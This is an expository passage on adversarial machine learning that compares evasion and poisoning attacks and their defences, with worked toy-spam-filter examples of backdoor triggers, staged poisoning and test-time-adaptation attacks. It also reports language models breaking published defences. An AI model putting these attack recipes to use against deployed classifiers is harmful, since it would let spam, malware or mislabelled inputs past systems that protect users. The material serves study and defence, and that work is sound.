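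Dropping useful features lowers accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust classifiers from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14 points.

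The trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. In practice, the gap has narrowed over the years but hasn't closed.

Adversarial training also takes more computation and data than normal training. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for each training step at nine times the normal amount. They trained their best CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, while the original dataset has 50,000 training images.

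In return, the defender gets resistance to the kind of change used in training. This does not guarantee that a robust network sees roughly what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 generated images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with individual participants about half the time, but this is weaker evidence of a mismatch with people than it looks. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them agrees with any given person, so their average agreement has to be 50%.

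Seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images provide better evidence. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. An attacker who isn't confined to tiny changes can still find many images that robust classifiers and people label differently.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a stronger attack might find changes that PGD missed. In 2011, Huang and colleagues wrote that nobody had proposed a proven defence against evasion. Randomised smoothing is now a proven defence against small changes. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard guarantee for this method in 2019.

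Suppose the noise on each pixel value is normally distributed with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "dog". An attacker who moves the photograph by a Euclidean distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if r is small, so the share of "dog" labels can't fall very far. In the worst case it becomes

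$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the photograph by 0.3 leaves the share at 75% or more. "Dog" is certain to keep its majority until the expression reaches one half, which happens at

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$$

No attack can change the smoothed classifier's label within this certified radius. The proof doesn't depend on how the underlying classifier works, so hidden or useless gradients can't make the result look better than it is.

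In practice the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 copies all get the label "dog", the defender can only be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which caps the radius at 1.23. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the photograph harder to recognise, which may lower p.

A radius of 0.64 also covers only small changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing all of them by the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74. The certificate covers a uniform change of only about 3/255. On an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, it covers a uniform change of less than half a brightness level.

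### Defences that failed and current figures

Both of these methods have held up for years, which is unusual. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, and in 2017 they also bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, mainly by including the detector in the attack's objective. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

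These were adaptive attacks, designed around the particular defence. If a defence includes a step with no gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. If the defence relies on randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Researchers began to test their own defences this way, but often not thoroughly enough. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, most of which had already passed an adaptive test by their designers.

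According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it is still unclear which approaches work. Language models may also be making defences easier to break. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could break published defences without help. One model broke 13% of the real defences and another broke 21%. Those results date from March 2025, so current models can probably do better.

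RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack and accepts results from adaptive attacks as well. In July 2026, Bunzel found these leaders in its four main rankings:

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

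On CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, the attacker succeeds on about 18 of every 100 images, and the classifier gets another six wrong without an attack. Ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91% on ImageNet.

All four leaders date from 2024 and use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes a trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. Because this could easily have been another way of hiding the gradient, the paper also tests an adaptive attack on a smaller network. Accuracy under attack still rose from 51.56% without the method to 55.26% with its stronger setting. The improvement is small, and most of the leaders' robustness comes from the underlying networks.

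Two papers from late 2026 report slightly higher figures for CIFAR-10. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reached 76.63% at 8/255 with a network of coupled oscillators that starts from a random state each time. They averaged the attack's gradients over 20 random draws, and they treat the RobustBench results as context because the tests differ. *DIGN* (2026), which uses noise, reports 76.11% under AutoAttack. Given what happened to earlier defences that relied on randomness, it seems wise to wait for other researchers to attack these two before treating either result as the new record.

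The benchmark itself may also limit progress. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of data, and predicted that it would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images. The attacks had changed the remaining tenth so much that the original labels no longer fitted. Reaching 90% with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate is a reason to look for better algorithms, which could greatly reduce the computation needed, but it doesn't prove that the gap will remain.

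Each of these figures applies to one distance measure and one budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that testing the same classifiers with several distance measures reveals failures that are missed when only one is used.

### Removing harmful examples from the training data

A defender against poisoning can inspect the evidence before using it. The Reject On Negative Impact test (RONI), which Huang and colleagues describe for SpamBayes, measures what each new message does to the filter:

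1. Train a filter on a trusted set of messages.
2. Add the new message and train a second filter.
3. Run both filters on a quiz set of messages with known labels.
4. Discard the new message for good if the second filter makes substantially more mistakes.

RONI rejected every message from the dictionary attacks, which had filled spam with long lists of ordinary words. Each one's effect on the error rate was more than five standard deviations from the median message's, so they were easy to identify. When the training set began with 1,000 messages, screening lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter labelled correctly from 98% to 95%, and raised the share of spam it labelled correctly from 80% to 87%.

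The dictionary attack is easy to catch because each message does so much damage. Poisoning the toy filter would be harder to catch. One "cheap pills" message labelled as legitimate lowers the score of "cheap pills" from 4.26 to 3.83. The filter still blocks the spam, so RONI would accept the message. If the defender tested each of 48 such messages separately against the original 200 emails, all of them would pass, but together they would cause the filter to let the spam through. RONI also has to retrain the classifier for every candidate message, which is easy for a filter that counts words but impractical for a large neural network.

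A less demanding approach is to discard outliers, such as examples unusually far from the average of their class, but the attacker may be able to influence that average. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) calculated how much damage any poisoner could do to a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. With 30% poisoned data and an outlier detector built from trusted information, the test error could not exceed about 7%, as long as the test data resembled the clean training data and the detector removed few genuine examples. When the detector learned from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%.

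*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) found the same weakness in a more modern setting. It studied an attack that changes only labels. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 planted a backdoor that made the network assign 99.7% of the images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. One way to find the flipped labels is to compare each image with its nearest neighbours and flag it if their labels differ. Using features from the poisoned network, this check scored 0.546 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using features from DINOv2, a network that had never seen the labels, the same check scored 0.967.

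Even the better check left about a quarter of the attack's effect in three harder cases. Catching more bad labels also stopped helping beyond a certain point. A detector's score is therefore a poor substitute for retraining the classifier and attacking it again.

Research on these defences also suffers from weak testing. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of 183 papers on defences against backdoors, found that the great majority tested only against older attacks in which the attacker controls the labels. Few included attacks with correct labels or attackers who adapted to the defence, and only about a fifth used ImageNet.

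### Limiting the influence of each example

The defender can also leave the poisoned examples in and use a learning procedure on which they have little effect. Robust statistics is the study of such procedures. For example, the numbers 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean and a median of 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,014, the mean rises to 212 but the median stays at 12. An attacker needs to control at least half the values to move the median as far as they like.

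Huang and colleagues applied this idea to their network traffic detector. The original detector looked for the directions in which traffic had the highest variance, a measure that exaggerates extreme values because it squares each deviation. In the new detector, Antidote, they replaced variance with a measure based on medians and set the alarm threshold in a similarly robust way. The junk traffic affected Antidote much less.

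For some methods, the defender can prove that a prediction will stay the same despite up to a certain number of poisoned examples. In deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, the defender divides the training set into parts, trains one classifier on each and lets them vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so one planted example can affect only one classifier's vote.

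Suppose there are 100 voters and they split 70 to 30 in favour of "spam". Each voter that the attacker turns narrows the gap by two, so the attacker needs 20 to produce a tie:

$$\frac{70-30}{2} = 20$$

The prediction is safe against up to 19 poisoned examples, or 20 if ties go to "spam", whatever those examples contain. Replacing an existing example can count as two changes, because it may remove an example from one part and add one to another.

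The proof is much like the one for randomised smoothing, since both rely on a vote that the attacker can shift only gradually. Here the attacker's change is measured in training examples rather than in distance from the input.

Each of the 100 voters learns from a hundredth of the data, so it is usually less accurate than a single classifier trained on everything. The vote also guarantees protection against only 20 poisoned examples, which may be too few. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes used 101 messages in an inbox of 10,000.

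Other certificates assume a limit on how much the attacker can change each example. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calls attacks with such a limit "bounded" and attacks that can insert arbitrary examples "unbounded". One technique it discusses, interval bound propagation, tracks a range of possible values for each parameter during training instead of a single value. If every classifier in the final range gives an input the same label, no poisoning within the assumed limits could have changed that label.

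### Using one kind of defence against the other attack

None of these poisoning defences fixes a classifier that was already evadable. The toy filter's 200 emails were all genuine and correctly labelled, so RONI would have no malicious messages to reject, and a spammer could still evade the filter by adding "meeting" and "agenda". Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest the same for images, since fragile features are real patterns in clean data. A voting certificate doesn't help either, because it covers a fixed input, and a reworded message gets a new vote.

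Adversarial training defends against evasion but doesn't correct poisoned labels, because it takes the label y in its formula from the training set. If a poisoner has labelled "cheap pills" as legitimate, the training loop searches for changes that make the filter block the message, then trains the filter to accept those versions too, which makes the mistake more robust. A smoothing certificate has the same limitation, since it proves only that the label stays the same for nearby inputs, not that it is correct.

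There are exceptions in practice, especially for backdoors. A backdoor makes the classifier react strongly to a small trigger in the input, and adversarial training discourages strong reactions to small changes. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, tested a close relative of adversarial training, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$$

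Like adversarial training, the penalty makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. The constant κ sets its strength.

Granziol planted backdoors in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a small L-shaped mark as the trigger. Stronger penalties made the backdoor work less often, but they always lowered accuracy on clean images. The penalty worked better when combined with random cropping and flipping of the training images, and the attacker then had to poison a considerably larger share of the data. Cropping and flipping alone did not stop the attack. Granziol also found theoretically that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simplified model of wide networks, because the penalty reduces the network's ability to fit any data, poisoned or clean.

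This is evidence that the two kinds of defence can overlap, but it comes from attacks with a visible trigger, so it gives little reason to expect protection from wrong labels that work without a trigger. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adapts adversarial training to this threat by simulating an attacker who tampers with labels during training.

A defender worried about both attacks can combine the methods, for example by adversarially training each of the 100 voters. The voters' training sets are together no larger than the original, so training them all might take about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. The lack of data is a bigger difficulty, because adversarial training has needed far more examples than ordinary training to reach its best results, and each voter would have only a hundredth of the original training set. The defender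 could add synthetic images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, but the voting guarantee would then hold only if the image generator was not trained on poisoned data.

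## When does an attack belong to both classes?

Some attackers act both during training and at test time, so their attack is partly causative and partly exploratory. In systems that keep learning from the inputs they label, a single message can also be both causative and exploratory.

### Attacks with a part in each phase

A backdoor attack needs both a pattern planted in the training data and a trigger at test time. Suppose a spammer invents two words, "zorbit" and "quenby", and gets ten harmless messages containing both into the toy filter's training set, correctly labelled as legitimate. After retraining, each invented word has a weight of −2.30. "Cheap pills" now scores 4.44, slightly more than its original 4.26, so the filter still blocks it. Adding "zorbit quenby" to the message lowers its score to −0.16, and it gets through.

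The ten messages make up less than 5% of the training set. They contain nothing about pills, so someone checking the labels would find no mistakes. Testing the filter on ordinary mail wouldn't expose the backdoor either, because nobody else uses those words.

The backdoor experiment by Dey and Islam had the same two parts. The attacker flipped 3% of CIFAR-10's training labels and later added the trigger to test images, so the 99.7% success rate measures the combined effect of both steps. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoors under poisoning, which is reasonable because the trigger only works on a classifier that has learned to respond to it. But the triggered image is also an altered input that the classifier mislabels, so it fits the definition of evasion too.

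Poisoning can also make an ordinary disguise cheaper. Against the original filter, the spammer had to add both "meeting" and "agenda" to "cheap pills". Planting a few "cheap pills" messages labelled as legitimate reduces the number of words needed:

| Planted messages | Words added to each spam message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "meeting" and "agenda" | −0.84 |
| 7 | "meeting" | −0.14 |
| 48 | None | Just below 0 |

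The spammer uses only evasion in the top row, only poisoning in the bottom row, and both in the middle row. Huang and colleagues note that a causative attacker can coordinate training and test moves in this way. The attack on the virus detector Polygraph is an example.

### Systems that keep learning

Evasion can also poison a filter that retrains on the mail it delivers. Suppose the toy filter adds every message it delivers to its training set as legitimate. The spammer sends "cheap pills meeting agenda", which gets through. After 48 copies, the filter has counted "cheap" and "pills" in 48 more messages labeled legitimate, and it now delivers "cheap pills" even without "meeting agenda". The spammer may not know that this spam has poisoned the filter.

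This only works if recipients don't report the spam. Huang and colleagues point out that a filter's mistakes affect which messages its user corrects. People notice spam in the inbox and may retrain the filter on it, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message that the filter has hidden. User feedback therefore protects better against the spammer in this example than against someone who wants legitimate mail blocked.

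Some systems learn directly from live traffic. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on one such system, Autograph, which generated rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph looked for machines that behaved as if infected, then derived blocking rules from the traffic they sent. The attacker's machine scanned the network so that Autograph would classify it as infected, then sent packets resembling the legitimate traffic that the attacker wanted to stop. Autograph learned to block that traffic, including other people's ordinary requests, so the attacker didn't need to alter any later input.

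The "boiling frog" study shows how an attacker can exploit regular retraining. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied the junk-traffic attack on a network-traffic detector. Huang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe the schedule:

1. At the start of each week, the detector retrains on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything that the old detector flagged.
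2. The attacker adds junk traffic along one route, but only slightly more than the week before, so most of it passes as normal.
3. The next detector learns from this junk and tolerates larger swings on that route.
4. After enough weeks, the attacker stops the junk and sends the real attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target.

The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly enough. The experiments ran for up to 20 weeks with four growth rates. Compounding makes the schedules very different:

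| Weekly growth in junk | Volume after 10 increases | Volume after 20 increases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10 times the first week's | 1.22 times |
| 2% | 1.22 times | 1.49 times |
| 5% | 1.63 times | 2.65 times |
| 15% | 4.05 times | 16.4 times |

The two faster schedules therefore raised the share of missed floods well above its usual 3.67% within a few weeks, while the two slower ones took many weeks to do so but were harder to notice.

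The junk has to get past this week's detector before it can influence next week's, so the poisoning depends on a series of successful evasions. In the games that define the two classes, part of one round's test set becomes part of the next round's training set.

Some retrained detectors are harder to mislead. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems, which also train on incoming data, were robust to poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a simpler detector that measures distance from a moving average. It proves that an unconstrained attacker can poison this detector, but that limits such as partial control over the traffic can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

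How much old data the detector keeps also matters. Keeping all of it makes the average much harder to move, but Huang and colleagues warn that it also makes the detector slower to adapt to harmless changes in traffic. A defender can't simply make the detector ignore new data, since the detector usually retrains in order to adapt to it.

### Adversarial examples as poison

An attacker can also use a test-time technique to produce training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), Fowl, Chiang and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10 but kept the correct labels. They trained a network on clean data, froze it, and used 250 steps of PGD to find small changes that increased its loss on each image. This avoids the bilevel optimization problem that makes poisoning deep networks hard.

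A victim who trained a new network on these images got 6.25% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images and 10% for guessing. Each pixel had changed by at most 8/255. Random noise with the same limit reduced accuracy only to 90.52%.

The explanation relies on the fragile features that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues found. An altered picture of a dog may contain faint patterns typical of cats, but it still has the label "dog". The new network learns to associate those patterns with dogs, so it may later call an ordinary cat a dog. It classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of their unaltered versions. When Fowl and colleagues changed the training labels to the wrong classes that their frozen network had assigned, test accuracy rose to 75.69%.

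The attack is much weaker if the victim has some clean data. With a tenth of the images left unaltered, the victim reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% from training on the clean tenth alone. The poison then does little more than make most of the dataset useless, but that may be enough for a poisoner who owns the data. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could alter its users' photographs before publishing them, so that nobody can train a good classifier on scraped copies.

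Adversarial training, usually a defence against evasion, raised accuracy on the fully poisoned dataset to 83.01%. It helps because the clean images lie within a small distance of the altered ones.

Even so, how an attacker computes a change doesn't determine the class of the attack. This one is purely causative because the attacker changes only the training data, and the test images that the network misclassifies are unaltered.

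### When one user's input changes another's label

Training and testing are hardest to separate in test-time adaptation. A classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog or snow, so an adaptive classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives while in use. It often processes these images in batches, and a batch may contain images from several users.

One common method uses batch normalisation, in which a network rescales its internal values by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Usually the averages come from the training data and stay fixed, but an adaptive network can recompute them from the current batch. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" if one internal value is above average. This value is 1 for a victim's photograph and averages 0 over the ordinary images. If an attacker supplies 10 of the 200 images in a batch, each with a value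 of 30, the batch average rises to 1.5. The victim's unaltered photograph is now below average and loses the label "dog".

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this kind of attack on six adaptation methods. In each trial they picked one ordinary image and a random wrong label, then searched for malicious images that would make the network give the ordinary image that label. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added noise, blur and bad weather. On CIFAR-10-C, the corresponding version of CIFAR-10, it succeeded about a quarter of the time with 10 malicious images and 83% to 93% of the time with 40.

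Their attacker knew the model's current parameters, could see every other image in the batch, and in the main experiments could alter the malicious images as much as necessary. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, assumed an attacker with less access, who couldn't see the model or its outputs but had similar data to train a surrogate on. One of their targets adapted to each incoming image by rotating it and training to recognise the rotation. Ten malicious images cut its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%.

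Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that earlier work had overstated the danger. Their attacker knew the original model but not its updated parameters, couldn't see other users' images, and had to attack while the system was running. Under these rules, a modified version of the attack by Wu and colleagues raised the error rate of TENT, a method that adjusts the network to make its answers more confident, only from 19.7% to 26.0% on CIFAR-10-C. A new attack designed for these rules raised it to 73.9%. But no attack in the same comparison raised the error rate of ROID, another adaptation method, above 20%; it was 16.4% without an attack. The risk therefore depends a lot on how the system adapts. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends these attacks to federated systems, in which each participant adapts a model to its own data.

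The hardest case to classify is a kind of backdoor that an attacker can plant without access to the original training. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, start with a clean model that adapts to batches from many users. The attacker submits slightly altered images, which shift the model so that it gives a chosen label to images in the batch that carry a trigger. The trigger could be a patch on an object that a victim's camera photographs, so the attacker never has to see the victim's images. On ImageNet-C, the model gave the attacker's label to between 88% and 97% of images with the trigger, compared with almost none without the attack. Predictions for other images stayed fairly close to normal, so a defender who monitors them might not notice the attack.

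One defence averages the model's parameters over many updates, so that no single batch has much effect. This cut the attack's success rate on one benchmark to about 13%, but altering the malicious images with blurs, crops and flips raised it to about 41%.

### Timing or change of state?

Either timing or change of state can determine which class these attacks belong to. An attack is causative by timing if the attacker acts before the classifier goes into service, and exploratory if the attacker acts afterwards. It is causative by change of state if the attacker's data change how the classifier labels other inputs.

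The standard definition uses a different criterion for each class. Barreno and colleagues describe a causative attacker as one who can influence the training data, and an exploratory attacker as one who doesn't influence the learned classifier. These descriptions cover every case for a filter that trains once and then stays fixed. But someone who attacks test-time adaptation influences the classifier but not the original training data, so a literal reader could conclude that the attack is neither causative nor exploratory.

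Applying both criteria to each case shows where they disagree:

| Attack | What affects learning | What the attacker does at test time | By timing | By change of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded spam, fixed filter | Nothing | Adds words | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Backdoor | Planted examples or changed labels | Adds the trigger | Both | Both |
| Poisoning plus a lighter disguise | Planted messages | Adds fewer words | Both | Both |
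| Adversarial examples as poison | Altered training images | Nothing | Causative | Causative |
| Disguised spam that the filter retrains on | Delivered copies | Sends those copies | Exploratory | Both |
| Attack on Autograph | Scans and imitation traffic | Sends that traffic | Exploratory | Causative |
| Boiling frog | Junk that passed as normal | Sends the junk, then the flood | Exploratory | Both |
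| Adaptation that updates parameters | Malicious images | Sends those images | Exploratory | Causative |
| Adaptation that recomputes batch averages | Malicious images, for one batch | Sends those images | Exploratory | Causative for one batch |
| Adaptation with a trigger | Malicious images | Sends those images and places the trigger | Exploratory | Both |

The criteria agree unless the classifier keeps learning after its initial training. The timing criterion could still work for the boiling frog attack if we treat each weekly retraining as a new training period. Each week's junk is then a test input in one period and a training example in the next. But this approach fails for a system that adapts to every batch before labelling it, because its training and test periods coincide.

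Whether an attack changes the classifier's state is the better criterion for deciding who is at risk. An attack that is purely exploratory in this sense leaves the labels of other people's inputs unchanged, while a causative attack can give an honest user a wrong answer even if no attacker touched that user's input. Defenders can also use the criterion to decide what to check. Checking the original training set won't stop malicious images that arrive after deployment, and a defence that examines only the victim's photograph will find nothing wrong with it.

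Timing still helps describe what access the attacker needs. Wu and colleagues note that their attacker needs only unlabelled test data, which makes the attack easier to carry out than one that requires access to the training set. Cong and colleagues' term "test-time poisoning" is helpful because it indicates both that the attacker acts at test time and that the attack changes the model.

However, "state" needs a careful definition. Some commercial cars store a road sign in memory after recognising it, so an attacker can use a fake sign to change what is stored. The classifier would still label the next image the same way, so this is ordinary evasion with a longer-lasting effect. Recomputed batch averages are different because they can change another user's result, even though the system may discard them as soon as it has labelled the batch. A practical test is to remove the attacker's data,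 run the system again and see whether it labels any other input differently. If it does, the defender also needs to know how long the effect lasts, since recomputed averages affect one batch while updated parameters can affect every later batch until someone resets the model.

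## Why are evasion and poisoning called the two main families?

Most attacks meant to cause wrong labels tamper with data either during training (poisoning) or at test time (evasion). The two also need different mathematics, and a defence against one rarely stops the other.

These reasons don't fully explain why evasion represents all test-time attacks. Someone who queries a classifier to copy it, or to learn whose data it was trained on, also acts at test time, but uses different methods and faces different defences. By the same logic, there should be at least three families. Evasion and poisoning must be called the two main ones partly because researchers have written so much about them.

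### What researchers study

The field is too large for anyone to sort by hand. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Evasion appears to be the most studied attack in smaller counts, but the evidence on poisoning is less clear.

*SoK*, a review of security research on healthcare AI, collected 109 papers. About 39% dealt with evasion and only about 7% with attacks on availability. Medicine may not be typical, since 36% of the papers concerned diagnosis from images, where evasion research is most developed.

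*FRAME* (2025), a method for ranking the risks to a particular system, draws on a dataset of attacks published in leading journals and conferences since 2010. Over 80% of the records are attacks on integrity, and 4% are attacks on availability. Integrity attacks include both evasion and much of poisoning, so these figures don't show how common each is. They do suggest that the pair seems to cover the field because most researchers ask how an attacker could cause a wrong answer, and evasion and poisoning are the two main ways to do that. The dataset may exaggerate this focus, because its creators included "evasion attack" and "poisoning attack" in their search terms. They also used a language model to extract the records, and its accuracy was 0.8 on the 50 they checked by hand.

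Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers cited in 16 surveys. The imbalance was greatest in a survey of black-box evasion, which cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish, because applying a known technique to a new target can be enough for a paper, whereas a defence has to withstand attackers who adapt to it. This incentive probably favours evasion over poisoning, because a researcher can test a new evasion attack on an already trained model but usually has to retrain the model to test a poisoning attack.

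Privacy attacks also have a large literature. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* examined the six most studied attacks: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model stealing, membership inference and property inference (learning facts about the training data as a whole). The last three are privacy attacks. The amount of research is therefore a better reason to call evasion a main family than to rank poisoning above privacy attacks.

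### Privacy attacks as a third family

The 2025 NIST report gives privacy attacks equal standing. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, they then discuss three major classes: evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The names "evasion" and "poisoning" indicate when the attacker acts, but "privacy" indicates only what the attacker wants. Sorting their main attacks by both stage and goal gives this table:

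| Stage | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Targeted poisoning, backdoors | Poisoning that causes errors broadly | None listed |
| Test time | Evasion | Inputs that slow the model down | Model extraction, membership inference, data reconstruction, property inference |

All the privacy attacks in the table are exploratory, because they leave the classifier unchanged. They form a separate family because their goal changes what counts as success. An evader needs a wrong label, while someone copying the toy spam filter can learn just as much from a correct one.

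Poisoning can also cause a leak, despite the empty cell. In their separate list for generative systems, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues include backdoors among the privacy compromises. An attacker can plant a backdoor during training that later makes the model reveal private information, so privacy attacks are mostly, but not always, exploratory.

*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) groups the same attacks by goal first. It separates "adversarial attacks" from resource exhaustion and information extraction, and divides only adversarial attacks into poisoning and evasion. This grouping gives the most defensible version of the two-family claim, which is that evasion and poisoning are the two main ways to make a model give wrong answers. However, the survey also uses "adversarial attacks" to mean evasion alone.

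*When AI reviews science* (2026) divides attacks into evasion, poisoning and "exploratory" attacks, and uses the last term only for probing a model to infer its structure or training data. Apart from this narrow use of "exploratory", the scheme is close to NIST's.

### Where security catalogues put evasion

Security teams often organise attacks by the steps of a break-in. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, does this in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *ATLAS* has 16 "tactics", such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact. Each tactic is a goal of the attacker, and the techniques listed under it are ways of achieving that goal.

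In the July 2026 version, evasion is a technique called "Evade AI Model". It covers altered data that a model fails to identify correctly and deepfakes that a model treats as genuine data. According to the entry, an intruder might use it to get malware past a detector or enter a system that checks faces or voices. MITRE grades the technique "realized", above "feasible" and "demonstrated".

This catalogue groups attacks by tactic rather than by whether they happen at training time or test time. Its description of attack staging, the tactic of preparing an attack on a model, mentions both poisoning the model and crafting adversarial data. Poisoned training data also appears under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold in a system. This arrangement is useful for tracing an intrusion, in which getting past a malware detector may be one of many steps. It is less useful for choosing how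 to defend the detector, because that choice depends on whether the attacker can reach the detector's training data.

*Threats through use*, part of OWASP's guide to AI security, does sort threats by timing. It places evasion among the threats that arise when people use a model. One of its examples is an email worded to avoid a spam filter.

### Which family worries practitioners?

People who build and protect AI systems have tended to rank the attacks differently from researchers. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Each could choose only one, although the published answers add up to 29:

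| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (recovering training data) | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

Counting backdoors as poisoning, that makes 14 votes for poisoning, 13 for privacy attacks and 2 for evasion.

The answers are weak evidence of how dangerous each attack is. Only 5 of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning ranked high because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. They also note that the organisations had no cars or drones, which may explain why nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world. An organisation can also reasonably fear poisoning most because of the damage it could do, while facing evasion far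 more often.

Later surveys have more participants but don't settle the ranking. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found concerns that span the families, such as unreliable decisions, leaks of business information and bias introduced into models. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 and concluded that all six attacks it studied could apply to systems in use. It also concluded that researchers often give the attacker more access than real systems allow, which it suggests may justify practitioners' modest concern.

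The most recent survey, reported in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung et al., 2026), had only 12 participants, some recruited through a conference in 2023. The researchers asked eight participants with experience of neural networks which attack on such a network seemed most plausible. Five chose poisoned training data, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse-engineering the model. Poisoning came first, as it had in 2020, but with only eight answers, its lead could easily be due to chance.

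*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes the same mismatch, in which most research on attacks is about evasion but practitioners are most concerned about poisoning and model theft. It also cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about.

Companies' rules for reporting security flaws show which attacks they are prepared to treat as their problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their rules. Those that did usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%) and adversarial examples (80%). The study also examined 320 public incidents involving such companies. Most concerned harmful or misleading content, so neither evasion nor poisoning describes the typical public failure of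 an AI product.

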